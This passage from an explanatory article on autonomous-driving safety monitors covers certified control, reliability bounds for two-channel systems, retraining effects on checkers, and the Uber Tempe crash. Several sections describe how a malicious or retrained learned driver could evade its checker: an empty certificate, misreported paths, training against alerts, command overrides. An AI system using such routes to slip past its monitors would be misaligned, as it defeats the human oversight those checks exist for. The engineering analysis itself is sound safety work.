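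These tests cover one scene of each kind, so they don't measure the rate of misses or false alarms. The car also ran without signatures, which the team tested separately in simulation. According to MIT CSAIL, by April 2022 the team had also successfully tested the lidar checker in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

Richmond made the checker faster by having the doer reduce each certificate from more than 25,000 points to about 70. This took the doer an extra 2.7 milliseconds but cut the checker's time from 3.3 milliseconds to 0.6.

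Shifting work to the doer also made the checker smaller. An earlier version, which Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe in a paper also called *Certified Control*, had 82 lines of code and had to sort the points itself. In the later version, the doer sorts the points and supplies a list of row heights, and the checker has 32 lines. The doer has 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many, with all but 98 of them in general-purpose libraries. The ratio would be far larger in a real car, where the doer would include neural networks.

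The checker's absolute size matters more than the ratio, because proving code correct takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify. They proved their own 32 lines correct by hand.

Their safety argument first proves that the code follows its specification, then shows that a certificate meeting the specification rules out obstacles above a certain size. The second part relies on the fact that if points reach from one end of a line to the other with no gap longer than δ, any stretch of the line longer than δ must contain at least one of them. An obstacle wider than the permitted gap would therefore cover a point, and that point would be too close. The team also checked this fact with Z3, an automated theorem prover, for up to about 100 points.

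Even so, the published specification has a flaw. It treats the rows of points and the row heights as separate lists and never requires them to be the same length. A malicious doer could send two heights, one at the top of the lane and one at the bottom, and no points at all. The heights would pass their checks, and every rule about the points would be satisfied because there would be no points to violate it. The checker would then approve driving ahead without any evidence.

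Signatures wouldn't catch an empty certificate, because it would contain no readings to verify. In the version Richmond describes, such a certificate fails the check that the points span the lane. A line comparing the lengths of the two lists would fix the later version. The proof didn't reveal the problem because the code does what the specification requires. A short, proven program can still be wrong, though mistakes like this are much easier to find in 32 lines than in 2,000.

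### What the certificates can't show

The lidar certificate rules out only obstacles above a certain size, which grows with distance. With one setting Richmond describes, the checker can rule out anything at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, it can rule out only things at least 90 centimetres wide. Richmond notes that this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Most pedestrians are also narrower than 90 centimetres. Requiring more closely spaced points would make the certificate larger and slower to check.

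An obstacle also has to be wide and tall enough, so a thin pole can go undetected. The height requirement is harder to meet because the team's scanner measures only 16 rows. If the rows are two degrees apart, they are more than 3 metres apart at 96 metres, so a car could fit between them. A motorway version would need a scanner with many more rows.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that the checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, because it examines each certificate separately and has no information about how things move. Without that information, it would raise constant false alarms in traffic. In the RSS example, a car travelling at 108 km/h could safely follow another at 42 metres because the car in front also needs room to stop. The lidar checker would treat the car in front as a stationary obstacle within the stopping distance and reject the certificate.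 Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates, but the doer would then have to prove how fast the car in front is moving.

The lidar certificate also assumes that the lane's position is correct. To check that position, the team designed a second certificate containing a signed camera image and the lane lines that the doer found in it. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then whether they match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot itself corrected within a few seconds. But it failed to confirm the lines when a queue of cars hid them or the paint had faded.

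The lane checker has 325 lines of code, but each check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car. The team built four malicious doers, which sent wrong lines, altered images, old images or nothing, and the checker caught all four. But it accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old, and a car at 108 km/h travels 24 metres in that time.

Jackson and colleagues trust this certificate less than the lidar one, because a lane line is a social convention and not a physical obstacle. A band of reflected sunlight can look like a lane line, which seems to be why a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier. They therefore tried a third certificate, which adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. But the checker cannot confirm the doer's calculation of where the ground is, so this version fails the malicious-doer test.

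Certified control assumes that designers can explain, step by step, why the doer's actions are safe. This is difficult if a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands. A separate program could still select lidar points to show that the road is clear, but many driving decisions have no such simple physical evidence.

### What a possibly perfect checker is worth

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a mathematical reason for keeping a checker small. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, and its target was to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might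 have no design faults.

They call such a system "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that a design fault will never make it fail dangerously, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
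3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. B's design is the same on every demand, so knowing that it has a flaw gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

probability of system failure per demand ≤ pA × pB

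If the doer fails on one demand in 10,000 and the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands.

The 10⁻³ is the probability assessors assign to the checker having a flaw, based on its design, proofs and tests. It is not a miss rate. Most likely, the checker is perfect and misses nothing. If it is flawed, in the worst case it gives no protection, and every car with the same checker fails once in 10,000 demands.

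This multiplication isn't valid for two complex channels, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure once in a million. But both channels fail on one hard demand in 100, so the system fails once in 10,000 demands, 100 times more often than the multiplication predicts. To calculate the true rate, engineers would need to know how strongly the two channels' difficulties overlap, which is very hard to measure.

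If a checker is too complex to be plausibly free of faults, pB is close to 1 and the bound is no better than pA. The checker may still prevent many accidents, but the bound does not reflect this. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, repeats that the product applies only where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect, and studies the related case of a "quasi-perfect" channel.

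### Where the bound stops helping

The 10⁻⁷ in the example holds only if no single cause can make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for shared causes, such as a common sensor or a mistake in the safety requirements, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, conservative value. The total is then about 10⁻⁵, 100 times worse than the product alone. In certified control, the lidar scanner is a shared cause. A signature proves that a reading came from the scanner, but not that the reading is correct.

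They also derive a version for monitors of systems that run continuously, which fits a car better. If shared causes are left out, the rate of dangerous failures is at most the doer's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the checker is imperfect. They consider a probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. A doer that produces one unsafe output per 100 hours, paired with a checker at 10⁻⁴, would have at most 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. This is 1,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹ used earlier.

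To meet the target, the doer would have to fail no more than once in 100,000 hours, and a QM rating provides no evidence of that. The bound is pessimistic, because even a flawed checker would probably catch most unsafe outputs. But taking credit for this would require measuring the checker's miss rate, which can't be done with road tests.

Aircraft guidelines are stricter about the doer than ISO 26262, which allows a doer rated QM. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the aircraft guidelines allow a system that needs Level A, the highest, to combine a Level A monitor with a main channel at Level C, which is still a substantial standard.

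### When the checker stops a car for nothing

A checker also adds a new risk, because it may intervene when the doer is driving safely. Littlewood and Rushby count these unwanted interventions separately and add the two risks together:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed failure and c₂ the cost of an unwanted intervention. M₁ and M₂ cover faults in shared parts. F_A is the doer's failure rate, and F_B2 is how often a flawed checker would intervene wrongly. P_B1 and P_B2 are the probabilities that the checker is imperfect in each respect.

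For missed failures, they consider a P_B1 of 10⁻³ very useful, because it multiplies a doer failure rate that is already low. Unwanted interventions don't depend on the doer failing, so if they have serious consequences, P_B2 may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless testing shows that even a flawed checker would rarely intervene wrongly.

A perfect checker can still intervene at the wrong moment if its rule doesn't identify danger reliably. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a higher probability of perfection would not have helped. The lidar checker's rule has the same weakness in traffic, where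 it would stop a car that was following another at a safe distance.

Designers may respond to false alarms by weakening the checker. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. This design let the doer suppress the checker's warning, a mistake that Koopman, Kane and Black warn against. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the fault earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

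The formula covers only unwanted stops caused by the monitor, but in certified control the doer can cause them too. If a bug prevents the doer from assembling a good certificate, the checker stops the car even when the road is clear. At 20 scans per second, the doer produces 72,000 certificates an hour. If one in a million is defective, the car makes an unnecessary stop about every 14 hours.

Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but acknowledge that this is a problem when stopping is risky. They suggest letting the checker combine evidence from several scans, so that one bad certificate would not stop the car. The checker would then need to store earlier scans, which would make it larger and harder to verify.

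Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the simple checker unchanged and add a more capable one, which may use AI, between it and the doer. Suppose the doer recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The simple checker detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. The middle checker also treats the box as an unknown obstruction, but it could have changed lanes earlier. It is too complex to count as possibly perfect, but it would make emergency stops rarer. Engineers would have to design all three parts together, because the parts can cause an unnecessary stop if they classify the same object differently.

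## A simulation study: what training the doer does to the checker

Developers who cannot show that their checker is perfect have to measure how often it misses. They also keep retraining a learned doer on new data, so the measurement is useful only if it holds for the next version. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether it does by training a simulated driver in stages and running the same checker with each version.

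### Five versions of one driver

The doer was a single neural network that drove a car in the CARLA simulator. It learned by trial and error, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. The team saved it at five points during training, labelled C1 to C5.

The checker used no machine learning and had its own lidar sensor. It compared two successive scans to calculate how far away the objects ahead were and how fast the car was closing on them. It triggered emergency braking when an object came within the car's stopping distance.

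Each version faced 2,400 trips, made up of 150 starting points, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Every trip ran twice:

1. The doer drove alone until it crashed or arrived, and the team recorded its actions.
2. The simulator replayed those actions with the checker running but its brake disconnected.
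3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the brake was connected. If the car then avoided the collision, the crash counted as prevented.

If the checker had been able to brake from the start of the trip, a false alarm could have slowed the car early on, and the car might never have met the hazard that caused the crash. The replay avoids this, but it makes the checker look better than it is, because the checker can prevent crashes in the replay but can't cause any. The checker raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, even 0.5% means one every 20 seconds on average. Some of these may have been early warnings of a real danger, because any alert before the last two seconds counted as false.

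### Fewer failures, more of them missed

These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Version | Crashes per km, doer alone | Share the checker missed | Crashes per km, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 24% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 31% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 28% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 43% | 0.125 |

C5 was by far the best driver on its own, but the checker performed worst when paired with it. C5 crashed 42% less often per kilometre than C2 without the checker, yet slightly more often with the checker active. The gap was widest with twice as many vehicles on the road, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the checker but 18% more with it.

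The complete car averaged 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5 across the four traffic conditions. An engineer who measured the checker's miss rate with C2 and assumed it also applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The rise in misses is probably not due to chance. The miss rate rose 19 percentage points from C2 to C5, and the sampling error on each rate is about two points if nearly all of the 600 trips in the lightest traffic ended in a crash. The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. The 4% difference in the lightest traffic could easily be noise, though the other three conditions differed in the same direction. But over all of training, from C1 to C5, the car with its checker became safer in every condition.

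C5 still drove very badly, crashing about once every 3.4 kilometres in light traffic, and all five versions come from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only that the effect can happen, so a safety argument can't assume that it won't. They don't claim that it is common in real cars.

### How a better doer can defeat the same checker

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a checker catches 90% of the doer's failures to brake for a stopped car, but only 20% of its failures to give way to crossing traffic. The table compares an old doer with two possible results of retraining it.

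| Invented numbers, per 1,000 hours | Old doer | Retrained doer A | Retrained doer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to brake for a stopped car | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Failures to give way | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| All failures | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| Caught by the checker | 76 | 22 | 16 |
| Missed | 24 | 18 | 29 |
| Share missed | 24% | 45% | 64% |

Doer A has learned to brake for stopped cars, the failure the checker was good at catching. Its failures fall by 60%, but crashes fall by only 25%. Doer B also fails less than half as often as the old doer, but it has some new failures to give way, and the car crashes more than before. The checker is identical in all three columns and catches the same share of each type of failure.

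Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour everywhere, so it can add failures as well as remove them, and nobody can tell from the new weights which failures have appeared. If the checker itself causes no crashes, crashes can increase only when retraining adds failures. Terrosi and colleagues don't break their crashes down by type, so it is unclear which ones C5 added.

Using the checker's alerts in training might make the problem worse. A doer that is penalised for every alert learns to avoid the situations that the checker can detect, but the penalty doesn't teach it to avoid the others. Terrosi and colleagues leave this as an open question. Such training would make the doer somewhat more like the malicious doer in Koopman, Kane and Black's thought experiment, whose failures are all ones the checker can't detect.

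### What has to be measured again

A measured miss rate therefore applies only to a checker paired with one version of the doer, and it also depends on the environment. Outside driving, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) found in *Blind to What They Can Fix* that after the environment changed, the checks AI agents had written for their own programs missed at least half of the failures in four of five domains.

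Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the doer and checker together after every change to the doer, which is far more work than testing them separately. For a target as strict as the one-in-ten-million miss rate calculated earlier, developers would have to collect tens of millions of unsafe outputs again for each release. This makes it harder for engineers to change a QM doer freely, which is one of the main reasons to use one.

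This problem does not affect Littlewood and Rushby's bound, because a perfect checker catches every failure, whatever mix of failures the doer produces. But a lidar monitor that misses a quarter of all crashes cannot be perfect.

Another response is to retrain the checker too. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a driving monitor that collects new training data where it is weakest. On dangerous moments that the original monitor had missed, the retrained one reached F1 scores of 48% to 49% at an unprotected junction and 22% to 26% in a second scenario. (F1 combines the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that were right.) Retraining helped, but most of the difficulty remains, and a checker that learns is as hard to build to ASIL D as the doer.

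### One checker behind several doers

Driving experiments since then have mostly paired one checker with fully trained doers instead of following one doer through training, but they still show how much the result depends on the doer.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, raced simulated cars at one-tenth scale. Their checker took each command from the doer and calculated every position the car could reach in the next second. If that region touched a wall, an obstacle or the region another car could reach, a slow, cautious controller took over. The checker was given the other cars' positions and speeds and assumed that they would hold their course for that second.

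The team tried three doers: a path follower, a program that steers for the widest gap, and a neural network that drives from camera images. With two opponents, obstacles on the track and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the results over five one-minute runs were:

| Doer | Runs with a collision, no checker | Runs with a collision, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 40% | 0% |
| Gap follower | 60% | 0% |
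| Neural network | 100% | 80% |

The checker eliminated the path follower's collisions in every setting tested. It performed worst with the neural network, the kind of doer for which engineers most want a checker. It did harm in one setting, at 0.5 m/s with two opponents, where the gap follower never crashed alone but crashed in every run with the checker. The cause isn't obvious, because the cautious controller drove most of the time in those runs but also did so at higher speeds, where there were no collisions. Musau and colleagues assumed the cautious controller was safe without verifying it.

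Having the checker look more than one second ahead removed the remaining collisions but led to many more interventions. Uncertainty also increased interventions. When the checker had to allow for 40% uncertainty in the car's physical parameters, the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80% to 37%. When the car also had to estimate its own position instead of being given it, the share fell to 18%.

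*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) calls this loss the availability cost and recommends reporting it alongside the safety gain and the remaining hazard. Terrosi's replay method measures the gain and the remaining hazard but cannot show how much driving the checker would have prevented.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks the commands of a learned driver, TransFuser v6, against five rules. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and cornering. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that doesn't. On simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards, the share completed cleanly rose from 70.7% without the guard to 81.3% with it.

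The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians (from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%) and with fixed objects (from 15.0% to 7.7%). Collisions with vehicles fell by only 30%, from 4.7% to 3.3%. If retraining stopped the driver from hitting pedestrians and fixed objects, the remaining collisions would be with vehicles, which the guard is worst at preventing, as in the invented table. The guard also reduced availability considerably. The car drove too slowly on 92% of routes, up from 72%, and more trips ran out of time.

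Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested only one version of the driver, and took its unguarded scores from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning it. The guard also looks for obstacles along the path the doer reports it will follow, so a malicious doer could report one path and steer along another.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a checker and recovery planner placed around three learned drivers. All three improved, and on one of the two benchmarks the weaker drivers gained more. This may be because the checker catches a smaller share of a good driver's failures, or because a weak driver has more failures to prevent, and the gains alone don't show which. The checker is also far from simple, since it uses neural networks to detect objects and a vision-language model to choose recovery manoeuvres.

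### A guarantee that survives retraining

In the invented table, the checker's overall miss rate changed from column to column, but its miss rate for each type of failure did not. This suggests that engineers could avoid the problem by proving that a checker catches every failure of a certain type, because the proof would remain valid however often they retrained the doer.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a checker for one type of failure, an obstacle that the doer's neural network fails to detect. The checker uses a conventional algorithm to find obstacles in lidar data. It follows each column of laser points outwards along the ground and marks an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees. If the doer has not detected that obstacle and the car could hit it, the checker brakes.

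Because the algorithm is simple geometry, the team could calculate how tall an object must be for the checker to detect it at each distance, and therefore the highest speed at which the car could still stop in time. In their simulated car, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for an obstacle as tall as the back of a saloon car, taken as 0.75 metres. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed.

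The study tested the limit in 2,400 simulated runs towards a stationary vehicle, in three configurations. In one, the vehicle was deliberately hidden from the doer. Below the limit, the checker did as well as a car that braked from the first instant, but above it there were more collisions.

The team also ran the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, it automatically matched all but 163. On inspection, the team attributed 153 of these to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, and so counted no misses. The result is encouraging, but the same object appears in many consecutive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

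The guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and trivially those moving away, but not a car that cuts in. It holds only if the obstacle is wide enough to reflect the laser and the air is clear. Bansal and colleagues estimate that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. In their formula, these shorter ranges lower the safe speed to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

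The checker also stops intervening once the doer has detected the obstacle, even if the doer then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues chose this because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and their checker cannot judge which is worse. As a result, retraining can't weaken the protection against undetected obstacles, but it could still produce a doer that detects an obstacle and hits it without this checker intervening.

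### Detecting the fault is not enough

Some failures involve no obstacle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) injected faults into a simulated car's high-level commands that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget. Existing collision checkers detected none of these faults, because each command was safe with respect to other traffic.

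Tsai and Hariri's own checker predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would break a mission rule or come too close to a collision. The rules, including the map of restricted areas, must be supplied in advance. The checker detected faults in 59% of 108 runs and raised the share of successful missions from 44% to 73%. In a smaller trial of 36 runs with a learned doer, it detected faults in 89% of runs and raised success from 28% to 75%. In runs without injected faults, it rejected 8% of acceptable commands at the prediction length they recommend.

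The checker's safe action was to stay in lane and slow down. The checker triggered this action in all 30 missions that still failed. Detection was late or absent in nine of them, and 24 involved a breach of basic driving safety, often in dense traffic. A better detector would have helped in some cases, but most needed a better safe action.

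## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: automatic checks replaced by a human

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no fault in itself or its sensors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

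### The last six seconds

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
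|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
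| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room left to steer around it; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

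For the first four seconds, the software never predicted that she would enter the car's lane. Her successive positions traced a path across the road, but the software kept discarding them. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block.

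### One second without braking

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the delay. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then delayed its response for one second, or until the operator took over, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

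After that second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Uber's limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was a little over 20 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. In police tests at the site, the car braked at an average of 9 m/s², enough to stop from 70 km/h in about 21 metres. Full braking from the moment of recognition might therefore have stopped the car just in time or, since brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force, reduced the impact to a much lower speed. Removing the delay but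 keeping the limits would still have left the car travelling at about 56 km/h, instead of the actual 63.

### The checker that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with City Safety, an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists using its own radar and camera. It was in effect an independent checker for collisions ahead, because another company had developed it and it didn't depend on Uber's classifications.

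Engaging Uber's software automatically switched off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. The Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands. The test car had no equivalent of the priority selector that Carnegie Mellon's design uses to choose between commands.

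Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, the upper limit of the system's range for pedestrians. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the simulation some support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that switching off the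 Volvo system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

### Where the burden went

With the Volvo system off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, the operator in the driver's seat was responsible for preventing a collision. Uber told its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It also had them record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Until autumn 2017, a second person in the car had done the recording. Uber then combined the two jobs, which let it run more test cars.

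The software did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking for one second. The delay was partly meant to let her take over, but she had to notice the danger herself. The software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The operator was also streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

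All the automatic parts did what their designers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions among components that each meet their requirements. Uber had a technical or practical reason for each of its decisions, but together those decisions left one distracted person as the only effective protection.

### Can a person be a high-integrity checker?

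A person meets two of the three demands on a checker fairly well. People can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle as a hazard without a written definition of every unsafe situation, and an alert driver can choose among several safe actions, such as braking, steering away or driving on to a better place to stop.

Even a conscientious operator could not come close to the high integrity that a checker needs. An operator who looks away a third of the time will probably miss a similar share of the failures that need an immediate response. The limit calculated earlier for a doer that fails once in 100 hours was one miss in ten million.

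Better driving software makes the operator's job harder. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as they become rarer, an effect called automation complacency. The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) argues that a safety case for road testing must therefore consider how well supervisors perform given the kinds and frequency of failures they will face.

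Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10 hours and an alert operator misses one in 1,000 of them. The car crashes once in 10,000 hours. Engineers improve the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 100 hours, but the operator gets bored and misses one in 50. The car now crashes once in 5,000 hours, twice as often. Terrosi and colleagues' simulated checker became less effective only because the doer's failures changed, whereas a human checker can also become less attentive.

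An inattentive operator is a hidden fault, like a monitor that has silently stopped working. Uber could have detected this fault because a camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash.

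Test cars still need human operators, because a developer can hardly test unfinished software on public roads without them. But people are a poor substitute for an automatic checker, and their attention needs monitoring too.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h. By then it had made several changes:

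- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed on which braking command takes priority in which circumstances.
- Uber removed the one-second suppression and let the software brake hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. It also let the braking build up four times as fast.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block.
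- A second operator returned to the car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person driving looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, since the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

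Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but that result applies only to low speeds. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h but 29 metres from 72 km/h. At the higher speed the software has to decide much earlier whether to brake, when its detections are less certain and unnecessary braking is more likely.

### Command override

Koopman, Kane and Black describe a related design mistake in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*. The designers let the doer override the checker's rejection of a trajectory if the doer itself rates the trajectory as safe.

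A doer usually proposes an unsafe trajectory because it has misinterpreted its surroundings. If it misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, it will plan a path through her and, because of the same error, report that the path is safe. Suppose a doer produces one unsafe trajectory per 100 hours and overrides the checker on half of them. An unsafe trajectory then gets through every 200 hours, however good the checker is. The doer is therefore safety-critical again and needs high-integrity development.

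An override is tempting in cases like the narrow alley mentioned earlier. Suppose a car 2 metres wide must pass through an alley 2.6 metres wide, and the checker requires half a metre of clearance on each side. The checker could safely accept a smaller margin at walking speed, but it would need more precise, high-integrity measurements of the walls and the car's own position. An override looks much easier because the doer already has the detailed map.

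Work on robots shows how hard it is to keep a monitor both safe and permissive. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* describes a method in which engineers model the hazards and a program generates monitoring rules that prevent them, taking into account how much the rules restrict the robot. When the program finds no suitable rules, the reason is often that the permissiveness requirement is too demanding, according to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a project page from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS. The laboratory therefore looked at how to suggest new interventions for the monitor.

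A milder intervention might have helped in Tempe too. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If it had begun braking gently then, at 2 m/s², it would have arrived about a second later, at 37 km/h, giving the woman that extra time to walk clear. A false alarm would have caused the passengers only a brief slowdown, so the software could have acted on much weaker evidence than it needed for an emergency stop.

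### How Tempe compares

Uber's design had a similar effect to a command override, because switching on the doer switched off the only independent automatic checker, as if the doer could overrule it in every situation. Uber's driving software then had to recognise dangers and brake for them itself, so the design failed the malicious-doer test unless the operator could step in every time. The one-second suppression also served the usual purpose of an override, which is to avoid unnecessary interventions.

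Uber had switched off Volvo's system because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands, not because it was too cautious, so the doer didn't overrule a checker that night. Uber's own software detected an imminent collision, but a fixed rule within that software stopped it from braking.

Uber also correctly gave the operator authority over the software. She could take control at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating, and the software could not prevent it.

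The remedies also differ. Designers can fix a command override by removing the doer's power to overrule the checker. Uber had to get Volvo's braking system working alongside its own, which required new radar frequencies and a rule for conflicting commands. If that rule let a gentle braking request from Uber's software replace a harder one from Volvo's, it would create the command override that the original design had avoided.

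## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023: a safe action that caused harm

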